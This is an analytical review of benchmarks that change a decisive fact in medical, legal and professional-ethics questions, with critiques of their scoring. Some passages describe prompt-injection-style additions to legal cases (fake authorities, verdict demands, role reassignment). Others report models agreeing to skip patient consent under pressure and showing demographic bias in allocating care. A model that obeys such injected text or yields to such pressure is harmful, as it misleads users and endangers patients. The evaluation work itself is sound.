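Under one rule, older adults should take a lower dose of immediate-release tramadol, a painkiller, if their creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Creatinine clearance measures how well the kidneys filter the blood. The patient in the question is 73 and has a clearance of 52, so the rule does not apply. Asked which of four painkillers needs a lower dose, the medical model Lingshu-32B noted the figure of 52 and identified "None of the above" as correct. It then reasoned that tramadol can build up in patients with weak kidneys, and chose tramadol as its answer.

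When models wrongly kept a warning, they mentioned the changed information in 85.6% of responses and selected the same medication as before in 69.8%. As with GPT-5's errors in MedEinst, they had usually identified the fact that should have changed the answer.

The tramadol question is a weak test because its correct answer is "None of the above", which many models tend to avoid. That option often becomes correct when a rule stops applying, so some of the models' difficulty with dropping warnings may be difficulty with choosing it. Hou and colleagues don't separate the two difficulties. Asking "Does this patient need a lower dose of tramadol?" would avoid the problem.

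The question also doesn't name the guideline it relies on, so a model could lose marks for following a more cautious source. The same problem arises with state versions of Rule 1.6.

Accuracy on the 183 questions varied with the kind of fact that changed. It averaged 84.5% for pregnancy, 51.5% for kidney function and dose thresholds, 46.8% for age thresholds and 30.0% for rules triggered by another medical condition. Models may do well on pregnancy because remembering that certain drugs are dangerous in pregnancy usually leads to the same answer as applying the rule. With a threshold, they also have to compare the patient's number with the right cutoff.

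### Questions with a misleading cue

The altered cases in *MedEinst* and the prescribing questions are still fairly ordinary. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces mARC-QA, a test of 100 new questions about unusual situations. Three physicians reviewed each question, and it stayed in the test if most of them thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate.

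The questions use three methods, sometimes in combination. Some contain a familiar cue and a fact that overrides it. Others make it tempting to diagnose or treat when the candidate should ask for more information, an option that appears in 53 of the questions. The third kind gives a number near a familiar cutoff and context that changes the cutoff. For example, an oxygen saturation of 90% would prompt treatment in many patients but is within the usual target range for some people with severe chronic lung disease. Here the candidate must first work out which threshold applies, whereas the tramadol rule has a fixed threshold and the candidate must decide which side of it the patient is on.

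One question describes a lethargic patient who has no brain and is taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots and makes bleeding more likely. The lethargy and the drug misleadingly suggest a brain bleed. The correct answer is to ask for more history, since the lethargy may be long-standing. GPT-4o suspected a bleed anyway, citing an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity.

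Kim and colleagues say that the missing brain makes a bleed impossible. This isn't certain, because an intracranial bleed is any bleeding inside the skull, and a living patient without the main part of the brain would normally still have a brainstem. The error is clearer in another question, where o1 was given a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb and proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

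Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among the models, at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. The physicians' lead was statistically significant, but five physicians, three of them from internal medicine, give only a rough idea of how doctors in general would do.

On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on these, about the same as on the other 80. When the researchers ran each question 15 times with trivial changes to the patient's age, the model was consistently right on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight.

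Kim and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the 20 questions aren't flawed, because they reason that ambiguous or mislabelled questions would have produced unstable answers. That may be true of ambiguous questions, but a mislabelled question would produce the pattern seen on the eight, where the model and most of the physicians reliably disagree with the official answer. The researchers also inspected those eight questions and found no systematic flaws, which is better evidence that the questions are sound.

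The test also has no unaltered versions of its questions, so a low score could come from the misleading cue, the strangeness of the situation or a reluctance to choose the option to seek more information. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect. They tested models available around the end of 2024 and left newer reasoning models to future work, so 52% is a poor estimate of how current models would score.

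### Asking models to write the edit

A model that understands why an answer is correct should be able to identify what would make a different one correct. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 MedQA questions and asked for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified other option correct. Each model then rewrote the question and answered the new version. An attempt was valid if the new answer was the specified option, the change was small, and a judge model rated it plausible.

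MedGemma succeeded on a question that asked for the loading dose of heparin, an anticoagulant, for a man weighing 50 kg. The dose is 60 mL/kg × weight × 0.5 units/mL, which gives 1,500 units. To make 3,000 units the correct answer, MedGemma changed the man's weight to 100 kg. GPT-4o mini failed on a case of inflammatory bowel disease, which it had to change so that a different biopsy finding would be correct. It changed the patient from a 24-year-old man to a 24-year-old woman, which did not affect the answer.

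Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid, or 25.3%.

| Model | Accuracy on the questions | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

Some of the target answers may have been impossible to make correct with a small change, because Purkayastha and colleagues always specified the first option that differed from the model's original answer. If the target in the heparin question had been 30 units, for example, the man would have had to weigh 1 kg. But impossible targets can't explain the lowest scores, since MedGemma succeeded on 63.3% of the same questions.

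In 385 of the 672 failed attempts, the model wrote a plausible change but didn't move to the target answer. It may have changed a fact that wasn't decisive, as GPT-4o mini did, or it may have changed the right fact but kept its old answer out of fixation. The test counts both as the same failure. A bad edit can also pass, because the model that wrote the edit also supplies the new answer. No clinician checked the results. Having a clinician answer the rewritten questions would show whether a model had found the decisive fact, regardless of whether it changed its own answer.

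## Changing a decisive fact in a legal case

Like the prescribing rules, legal rules have explicit conditions, so a single new fact can settle whether a rule applies. A prosecutor must prove certain facts, called the elements of the crime, and exceptions such as self-defence can remove liability even when every element is present. With a list of the elements and exceptions, a researcher can work out before the test which edits should change the answer.

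Most of the tests so far use Chinese criminal law. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark on the law of Taiwan, explains that judges in civil-law systems apply statutes directly to the facts instead of comparing the case with precedents. A written list of elements is therefore a more complete guide to the correct answer in China than in a common-law system.

### Theft or fraud

Suppose a question asks what crime, if any, a man has committed under Chinese law.

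> A 30-year-old man tells the owner of an antique shop that a museum has sent him to collect a valuable vase for an exhibition. He is lying and intends to keep the vase. The owner believes him and hands it to him.

This is fraud, because the lie led the owner to give up the vase. If the last sentence instead reads "While the owner is in the back room phoning the museum, he leaves with the vase," the crime is theft, because the owner never agreed to let him take it. The man tells the same lie in both versions, so a model that associates impostors with fraud will get the second version wrong.

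Other edits to the same case also have predictable effects. Replacing the vase with a painting of the same value doesn't change the answer, and neither does making the man 45. But if he is 15, he has committed neither crime, because the age of criminal responsibility for theft and fraud in China is 16.

### Additions that should not matter

The forerunner of these tests, *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used only edits that should not change the correct answer. It turned the facts of Chinese criminal cases into four-option questions, with wrong options that were crimes lawyers easily confuse with the correct one. It then added irrelevant or misleading material to each question. The table shows accuracy on 3,323 questions for Farui, a legal model from Alibaba Cloud, and two general models.

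| Addition | Farui | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 67.1% | 67.9% |
| "It was a fine day" | 84.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| A dark night, perfect for murder | 82.5% | 66.8% | 64.3% |
| The offender once committed a similar crime | 80.6% | 66.0% | 43.2% |
| A pupil thinks it was a similar crime | 74.3% | 54.7% | 42.3% |
| A judge or lawyer thinks so | 55.5–66.0% | 47.8–52.8% | 37.9–38.8% |

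The weather barely affected accuracy, but a wrong opinion lowered it a lot, even when it came from a schoolchild. These models are old, and newer ones may be less affected by such opinions.

Hu and colleagues also added elements of a similar crime, taken from the wording of the law, to the end of the case facts. This cut Llama 3's accuracy from 67.9% to 43.0%. If the added text amounts to a new fact, for example that the owner handed over the goods because of a lie, the similar crime may have become a defensible answer.

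Because every edit was meant to preserve the answer, the hypothetical repeater would also have looked perfectly robust.

### Edits of both kinds in one test

*Which Changes Matter?* covers both edits that should leave a model's answer unchanged and edits that should change it. The first kind includes paraphrases, references to statutes that don't apply, instructions to reach a particular verdict, and changes to the defendant's gender, ethnicity or wealth. The second kind alters the act, the amount taken, the harm, the defendant's state of mind or an exception such as self-defence. Another group of questions tests the boundaries between similar crimes, such as theft and fraud.

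The test of edits to facts uses 8,000 pairs built from short criminal fact patterns, which average 135 Chinese characters. The model gets no answer options and must list every article of the Criminal Law that applies, including those that define crimes and those on general matters such as repeat offending.

In one pair, the original is a bribery case. The edit adds an intermediary, a benefit received in return and the suspect's surrender to the police. The correct list of articles then gains Article 67, which covers surrender and concerns the suspect's sentence, not whether the suspect committed bribery. This isn't a minimal pair, because three facts change at once.

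The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 alone and for LexGuard, a system that Chen and colleagues built around it.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match with the correct statutes | 0.7235 | 0.8101 |
| Change alignment | 0.7434 | 0.8353 |
| Statute correctness | 0.6911 | 0.7702 |
| Exact selection among similar statutes | 58.57% | 88.71% |
| Invariance under misleading additions | 0.0573 | 0.2602 |

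The paper defines change alignment in two incompatible ways. The main text counts any changed answer, right or wrong, so a model that always changed its answer would score 100%. The appendix defines it as the average score on edits that change the correct answer, with responses marked against the statutes that apply after the edit.

The published figures are consistent with the appendix. For GPT-5.2, with or without extra prompting, the overall score equals 62% of the change alignment score plus 38% of the statute correctness score, as would be expected if the overall score pooled two groups of cases. A count of changed answers would be very unlikely to produce this match.

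The same arithmetic suggests that the paper mislabels statute correctness. The appendix defines it as the share of answer-changing edits after which the model's list is exactly right, but the figures seem to be average scores on answer-preserving edits. If so, GPT-5.2 did slightly better when a decisive fact changed (0.7434) than when none did (0.6911). A model that tended to repeat the original answer would probably do worse when a decisive fact changed. However, the two groups contain different cases, and the paper gives no score for the unaltered versions, so readers cannot calculate an accuracy drop or paired accuracy.

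GPT-5.2's score of 0.7434 averages the match on crime-defining articles with the match on general ones, so it doesn't mean that the model handled 74% of the decisive changes correctly. In the bribery example, a model that overlooked the surrender could still get full marks for the crime-defining articles. The number of cases the scores cover is also unclear, because the breakdown for LexGuard lists only 296 instances out of 8,000 pairs.

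### Similar statutes and misleading additions

When at least one statute in a group of similar ones applied, GPT-5.2 selected exactly the right ones 58.57% of the time. It left out an applicable statute in 39.39% of cases but chose a wrong one from the group, for example by calling a fraud a theft, in only 6.39%.

The invariance of 0.0573 means that GPT-5.2 gave the same list of statutes before and after an edit in fewer than 6% of pairs. Chen and colleagues made these edits by adding text designed to mislead the model, so the figure does not measure the effect of ordinary rewording. The added text contained a citation to a made-up authority, a demand for a particular verdict, a new role for the model or an imitation of the format of an answer.

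The measure is also very strict, because adding or dropping a single article counts as a change. The cases in this test come from real judgments, to which about five articles apply on average. Chen and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.2 lists different articles when it reads the same unaltered case twice.

Their other figures imply that GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right list for only about 2% of these cases without the misleading text. The test can therefore show that the output is unstable, but there were very few correct answers that an attack could make wrong.

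### Checking the conditions with a solver

LexGuard is designed to make the model apply every condition of a statute. It first translates the statutes into formal conditions. Two copies of the model, one acting as prosecutor and the other as defence lawyer, then list the facts and suggest statutes. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold together, rejects any statute whose conditions the facts don't meet. Each case takes about 107 seconds and costs eight US cents.

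The scores improved on every measure in the table, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two systems may not have answered the same questions. LexGuard's results on similar statutes are consistent with 55 exact selections, six omissions and one wrong choice out of 62 cases, but GPT-5.2's percentages can't come from 62 cases.

A worked example in the paper shows a more basic limit, which is that the solver can confirm conclusions based on facts the model got wrong. In the case description, police arrested a man who had sold 2 grams of methamphetamine, and he confessed. His record included administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. The two copies of the model reported instead that he had turned himself in and had previous convictions, and the solver confirmed that the provisions on voluntary surrender and repeat offending applied.

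Both conclusions follow logically from facts that the model got wrong. The solver can ensure that a decisive fact has its proper legal effect, but the model still has to read the fact correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that extraction errors can spread through the system and that the system can't fully capture deliberately ambiguous provisions.

### Pairs checked by lawyers

*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has a better-documented set of 11,478 case pairs covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. In each original case, the facts establish the charge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote the case so that the charge fails for one of three reasons: an element of the offence is missing, the act is justified (by self-defence, for example), or the defendant is not responsible because of age or mental illness.

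Two criminal-law students independently reviewed every pair, and a law professor settled their disagreements. Together they rejected 1,086 of 12,564 pairs that had already passed an automated check. They rejected some because another act in the same case still established the charge, as it would if a man stole three times and the edit explained away only one theft.

Wang and colleagues tested the base versions of two small models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B. The models wrote out no reasoning when judging whether the charge was established. The published percentages imply that Qwen found the charge established in both versions of 617 of the 1,150 test pairs (54%), and GLM did so in 518 (45%). Paired accuracy was therefore at most 46% for Qwen and 55% for GLM. These figures are evidence that small models lean strongly towards finding guilt, but they provide little evidence about GPT-5.2 or any model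 that reasons before answering.

The more useful finding came from training. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on other pairs from the collection, it judged both versions correctly in 96.3% of the 617 pairs that it had failed. They then gave it a different test, based on 200 cases from another collection. Each case came in four versions:

- all the facts that support the charge
- enough of the facts to establish it
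- some relevant facts but not a decisive one
- the accusation alone

On the last two versions, the fine-tuned model still found the charge established 96.5% of the time, up from 63.0% before training. It had become almost perfect on the pairs but worse at noticing missing evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts specific to how they built the pairs. One may come from their requirement that every edit based on mental incapacity mention a forensic psychiatric evaluation, since a model could learn to treat those words as a sign of innocence.

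Their own remedy makes a small, direct change to the model's weights and penalizes changes that disturb correct guilty verdicts. It fixed fewer of the 617 pairs (76.3%) but lowered the false-guilty rate on the second test to 49.5%. High paired accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that a model applies a rule if it was trained on pairs made the same way.

### Changing the law instead of the facts

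A researcher can also keep the facts and change the rule. *TW-LegalBench* describes an earlier benchmark, LawShift, which tested models on amended statutes. The models tended to apply the old law from their training data. In the vase case, a researcher could raise the age of criminal responsibility to 35, and a model making this error would still answer that the 30-year-old is guilty.

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, report what looks like the opposite problem, in which models rely too much on altered legal texts. They wrote 1,127 four-option questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered with no documents, with the two legal texts, and with misleading versions that changed dates, thresholds, the scope of a rule or the relationship between provisions.

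For comparison, Molfetta and colleagues did the same with MedQA, using background passages written by a language model.

| Model | Law, no texts | Law, correct texts | Law, altered texts | Medicine, no texts | Medicine, correct texts | Medicine, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
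| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

Scores on the legal questions fall sharply when the texts are altered because the answer key stays the same. One question asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. In the original texts, a new regulation covers saithe while an older one still covers herring. In the altered version, the new regulation applies to all fishing voyages and replaces all temporary arrangements, and the herring provisions have been moved elsewhere. A model that applies the altered text will answer that the new regulation covers both fish, which is scored as wrong under the unchanged key.

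In another question, the alteration raises a financial threshold from 2,800 to 2,900 million ECU, the European currency unit of the time. A careful lawyer who had only the altered document would use 2,900. These edits in effect change the correct answer, but Molfetta and colleagues score them as if they preserved it.

The prompt warned that details might be incomplete or misleading, which gave some reason to doubt the texts. But a model could check an obscure threshold only if it had memorised the original. Gemini had answered 70.5% of the questions correctly without any texts, so it evidently abandoned many answers it could have given from memory. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, which could be to apply the supplied law or to detect that it had been altered.

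Models that read the texts more accurately would also lose more points on this test when the texts are altered. This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B, which scored lowest of these models with the correct texts, scored highest with the altered ones. Molfetta and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that stronger models defer more to false authority. Marking the answers against the altered texts as well would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

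The comparison with medicine doesn't show that the problem is specific to law, since four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical passages than with altered legal texts. The two GPT-OSS models did much better in medicine, perhaps because the question still included the patient's case, which they could compare with the passage. The large gains from correct legal texts are unsurprising, since few models will have memorised fishing rules from 1983, while MedQA covers standard medical knowledge.

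Molfetta and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options is correct". On MMLU's professional law questions, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 37.6% for Gemini and from 66.9% to 38.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy fell less on professional medicine, from 94.9% to 71.7% for Gemini and from 95.7% to 80.3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

They conclude that legal models rely on exam conventions. Gemini's score of 54.6% on the law questions without the stem partly supports this. But as with medical questions that ask for the best choice, the second-best option may simply be hard to reject.

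### From case judgments to bar exams

None of these studies changes a decisive fact in a bar-exam question. The closest edits were by Molfetta and colleagues, who changed the answer options in MMLU professional law questions, and by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, who changed the numbers in US tax cases. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) swapped the legal authority that a model had to apply, but not the facts. They also describe FACET, which changes the facts of US tort cases (claims for injury or loss). Models updated their account of which factors mattered when the factors were moderately standard for that area of law, but not when they were highly standard.

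The Chinese results probably carry over in part to bar exams. Much of answering a bar question on theft or murder is matching facts to the elements of the crime, and the short fact patterns in *Which Changes Matter?* are closer to an exam question than a full judgment is. But most of GPT-5.2's errors on similar statutes are omissions, which would matter less on an exam, where the candidate picks one option instead of listing every relevant article. The options can also point to the decisive fact. A model that misses self-defence in a long judgment may account for it when an option reads "No, because he acted in self-defence."

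The lean towards guilt is less likely to carry over to bar exam questions. Published Chinese criminal judgments almost always end in conviction, so a model trained on many of them would tend to predict conviction. Bar examiners write many questions in which the defendant should go free, so a model trained on thousands of practice questions would have learned a different pattern.

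## Altering questions about professional duties

Codes of professional conduct are less uniform than a theft statute, which lists what a prosecutor must prove. Some duties have explicit exceptions, as confidentiality does for the lawyer in the Roth question. Others, such as a doctor's duty to act with integrity, leave much more to judgement. Exam questions on professional conduct draw on both kinds of duty, so it is often harder to say in advance which edits should change the answer.

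### Scores on unaltered questions

Models' scores on these questions vary widely, partly because the marking schemes differ. *Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) gave six free chatbots the official practice version of the UK's Professional Dilemmas paper, which helps to decide which doctors get specialist training posts. Scores ranged from 59.3% for Grok to 70.9% for Gemini. Each chatbot answered the 22 questions once, and the differences between models were not statistically significant.

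Half of the questions ask for the three most appropriate actions from a list of eight or more, and the models averaged 80.3% on these. The other half ask candidates to rank four or five actions, and the models averaged 57.2% on those. Ahmed and colleagues gave one mark for each action in the right place, so a candidate who put the best action last and kept the others in the right order would score zero. In 21 of the 54 answers to five-action questions, the model scored three marks because it swapped two actions and placed the rest correctly. The real exam gives more credit for near misses, so the models would probably score higher on it.

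The exact order of five actions also depends more on the examiners' judgement than on any stated duty, so swapping two of them is weak evidence that a model misapplied a duty. The answer key has been public since 2023, but the models' low scores on the ranking questions suggest that they hadn't memorised it.

ChatGPT did much better on an honesty test for doctors. *Meet your new medical ethicist* (Sokol, 2025), a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, describes a test with 22 scenarios, in each of which the candidate picks the best and worst responses. OpenAI's o3 scored 43 out of 44, while 139 fourth-year medical students averaged 39.8. Its one error was failing to recognise that a requirement was mandatory. It corrected the answer after Sokol told it what was wrong, so the correction is little evidence of understanding.

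Sokol later wrote an 11-scenario test of professional boundaries. In *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics*, he reports that ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got full marks in January 2026 and DeepSeek lost one mark. He keeps the scenarios private, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them. But he removed at least one scenario because his panel of ethics professors disagreed about it, and leaving out disputed scenarios makes the test easier.

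*Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (Zelenski, 2026) tested two models on 200 ethics and legal questions from US medical question banks. GPT-4o got 140 right (70%), about the same as the average human user, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 180 (90%). The study asked each question at least three times with identical wording. GPT-4o's answer varied on 30 questions and Claude's on 19.

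The comparable figure for lawyers' conduct dates back to 2023, when GPT-4 scored 74% in a trial by LegalOn, an estimated 6% above the average human candidate.

### Familiar dilemmas with the conflict removed

In a well-known medical ethics case, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics*, altered cases like this one to remove the dilemma. They published a later article on the same subject in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. In their version of the transfusion case, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where the two senior authors work.

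The researchers also altered a riddle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, according to a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). Seventy answers per question are enough to show whether models tend to fail on that question, but they are weak evidence about other questions. Mount Sinai describes only these two cases and gives no error rates. The article also presents its examples as ones on which models struggled, so they are good evidence that models make this mistake but poor evidence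 of how often.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Reasoning did not reliably prevent the mistake at the time, since o1, a reasoning model, also sometimes gave familiar answers.

The transfusion edit changes a decisive fact, the parents' consent, but not whether the child should get the blood. A model that ignored the consent could still recommend the transfusion, and a marker who looked only at the recommendation would mark it correct. A better question would be whether the hospital needs a court's permission. It generally would if the parents refused and there was time to ask, but not if they agreed.

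The riddle is weaker evidence about duties, because identifying the surgeon doesn't involve applying a duty. A person who recognised the riddle might also assume the questioner had misquoted it. That assumption would be less reasonable in the transfusion case, which reads as a description of a patient.

### Changing who the patient is

Most duties to patients don't depend on their race, gender or income, so adding these details to a question usually shouldn't change the answer. Sorin, Korfiatis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions* with 100 clinical scenarios. Each posed a yes-or-no choice between two ethical principles, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. They ran the scenarios with and without 53 social descriptions, ten times each, on nine models with downloadable weights, including Llama-3.3-70B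 and Qwen2.5-72B.

All nine models changed some of their choices. Descriptions of high income led to more utilitarian choices, which favour the greatest overall benefit, and descriptions of marginalised groups led to more choices favouring autonomy. *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that models made the utilitarian choice least often for a "Black Transgender woman (she/her)" (6.7%) and most often for "Billionaires" (17.0%).

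These two figures are the lowest and highest of 53, so the typical difference between descriptions is smaller. The published confidence intervals are about as narrow as 9,000 independent answers would give, but the answers for each description come from only 100 scenarios, so results for a different set of scenarios could differ by more than the intervals imply.

A greater difficulty is that the scenarios set one principle against another, so a changed choice isn't necessarily an error. Whether a description should matter depends on the duty in question:

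- Race and income have no bearing on whether a competent adult may refuse an operation.
- Age can decide who has the right to consent.
- Religion may help to establish what an unconscious patient would have wanted.
- Wealth may matter if the question is who should receive financial help.

A study that averages over many scenarios and descriptions mixes changes that are clearly wrong with some that a doctor could defend.

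In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity. They asked the chat version of GPT-5 which of two patients should get a scarce resource, such as an early appointment, and told it that both had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. From 30,618 comparisons, they estimated how often the model would choose a patient with a given characteristic over one with the reference characteristic. If the model had no preference, each estimate would be 50%.

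| Characteristic | Compared with | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Major donor to the hospital | Non-donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of the hospital's leaders | No connection | 30.6% |
| High-status job | Hourly or service work | 30.5% |

The order of the patients also affected the model's choices, and it chose the patient listed first in 76.6% of comparisons. The figures in the table average over both positions.

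The model had to pick one patient and couldn't declare a tie or choose at random, so no single choice was wrong. But the consistent pattern is strong evidence that supposedly irrelevant details affected its decisions. One of the seven scenarios is less clear because the resource was a financial support package. The instructions made the patients' clinical needs equal but not their finances, and an investment banker probably needs the money less. The preference against high-status jobs appeared in all seven scenarios and was strongest in that one.

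### Adding pressure to breach a duty

Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* describes a test of whether a senior doctor's order to skip a professional duty changes models' answers. The duties include obtaining consent, protecting confidential information and checking critical results, and such an order doesn't make skipping them acceptable. In one case, someone asks the doctor to perform a man's non-urgent procedure without formal consent to keep the procedure list on schedule. Among the answer options, A and B are unsafe and C and D are safe.

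The researchers added one of six kinds of pressure, including a direct order, a threat to report the doctor, and a claim that colleagues had already complied. Models chose option A 8.8% of the time with no added pressure and 10.5% with a direct order. A short reminder to follow safety rules had a larger effect, lowering the no-pressure rate to 6.1%.

Some of the 8.8% may be due to position bias, because the most harmful action was option A in all the published examples. Option B was usually a half-measure, such as getting verbal consent and doing the paperwork later. Models chose B only 0.9% of the time, though a tendency to cut corners might have led them to choose it fairly often. Shuffling the options would show how much of the preference for A was due to its content.

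The test also can't detect excessive caution, because the duty holds in every version of a case. A model that always refused and referred the matter to someone more senior would get a perfect score. Like the hypothetical repeater, it would fail only if a decisive fact changed, for example if the patient was unconscious and would die without immediate surgery.

### Retelling everyday dilemmas

How someone tells a story can affect a model's moral verdict more than trivial details do. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

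Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited the posts. For trivial edits, it removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or changed a detail such as the weather. To change the viewpoint, it retold the conflict in the first or third person without the forum's usual language. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all kept the original conflict.

| Model | Unaltered post: three runs not all the same | Changed after a trivial edit | Changed after a change of viewpoint |
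|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models' ordinary inconsistency largely accounts for the verdicts that changed after trivial edits. Their baseline for that inconsistency is probably too high. It is the share of posts on which any of three runs disagreed, whereas the flip rates compare one run on the edited post with the majority verdict on the original. If a model wavers between two verdicts, one new run on the unaltered post would differ from the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as the baseline suggests. That would be about 3–6% on average, so trivial edits probably had a small effect of their own on every model except DeepSeek.

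The change of viewpoint had a much larger effect, but most of that effect seems to come from something other than viewpoint, such as losing the forum's language or ending with a different question. People on the forum already write in the first person, yet first-person retellings still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for third-person retellings.

Changing the instructions had a similar effect. On a smaller sample of unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets out the model's task, changed 22.5%.

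These changes are not necessarily errors, because the posts have no official answers and do not test professional duties. The verdicts changed most in cases open to argument. Across all the edits to the posts, including some that added remarks about who was to blame, 54.0% of verdicts that blamed no one changed, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed the other person. Models' answers may change less when a professional code gives a clear answer. The same caution applies to the 19.8-point drop on reworded ethics questions.

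### What a set of duty-based pairs would need

None of these studies takes a clause from a code of conduct and changes the one fact that decides whether its exception applies. The subjects of the US legal ethics exam would be a good place to start. NCBE's list of them includes confidentiality, conflicts of interest and the safekeeping of clients' money.

Each pair would need a stated duty, an exception and one fact that triggers the exception. A third version, with a fact that seems to trigger the exception but doesn't, would catch models that rely on a simple cue. The table gives two examples. The conflict-of-interest rule is a simplified form of the ABA's Model Rule 1.7, and the consent rule is a general principle whose details vary between countries.

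| | Conflict of interest | Consent to surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A lawyer must not represent two clients whose interests conflict | A surgeon must not operate without the patient's consent |
| Exception | Both clients give informed consent, confirmed in writing, and she reasonably believes she can serve both well. It never covers a lawsuit between them | The patient can't consent, the operation can't wait, and he hasn't validly refused it in advance |
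| Case | Two partners with conflicting interests want the same lawyer to draft the agreement that splits up their business. She reasonably believes she can serve both well | An unconscious man needs an operation, and nobody else has authority to consent for him |
| Question | May she represent both? | May the surgeon operate now? |
| Exception doesn't apply | Both gave informed consent by phone, but nobody has confirmed it in writing: no | The operation can safely wait until he wakes: no |
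| Exception applies | Both gave informed consent and confirmed it in writing: yes | He will die within the hour without it: yes |
| Misleading version | Both confirmed their consent in writing, but they want her to represent them in a lawsuit against each other: no | He will die within the hour without it, but he is carrying a valid written refusal: no |

A model that looks only for written consent would get the first two versions of the lawyer's case right and the misleading one wrong. A model that always answers "no" would get two of the three right but never all three. The best measure is therefore the share of cases in which a model gets every version right. Random guessing would get all three versions right 12.5% of the time, compared with 25% for both versions in a pair. The set should also include cases in which the usual answer is "yes", so that a model can't get most answers right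 just by being cautious.

Existing questions could provide some of the material, but they would need editing. In a scenario that Sokol discarded from his honesty test, a doctor has no insurance for an operation. The best answer is not to treat the patient and to recommend colleagues who could. In an altered version, the doctor's policy could have started yesterday, which would allow the doctor to operate. The options would have to be reworded to fit both versions, because one of them, "Operate on the patient without insurance", would no longer make sense. A misleading version could add that the patient agrees to go ahead without insurance, which doesn't remove a UK doctor's obligation to have it. This would test whether models miss a mandatory requirement, as o3 did.

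Changing one fact can also make a question too easy. In a sample question from the US medical licensing exam, quoted by Zelenski, a dying man's wife reports that he never wanted mechanical ventilation, while his daughter insists on it. If the wife reported instead that he did want it, the correct answer would change, but the family would no longer disagree, much like the transfusion case with the conflict removed. To keep the disagreement, the daughter would also have to oppose ventilation, which would require a second edit.

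Professionals should answer every version independently before anyone sets the answer key. Their agreement can depend on what the question asks. In the scenario discarded from Sokol's boundaries test, a relative is curious about a doctor's celebrity patient. All four professors agreed that the best response was to disclose nothing more, but they split among three responses when choosing the worst. The scenario would be usable if it asked only for the best response.

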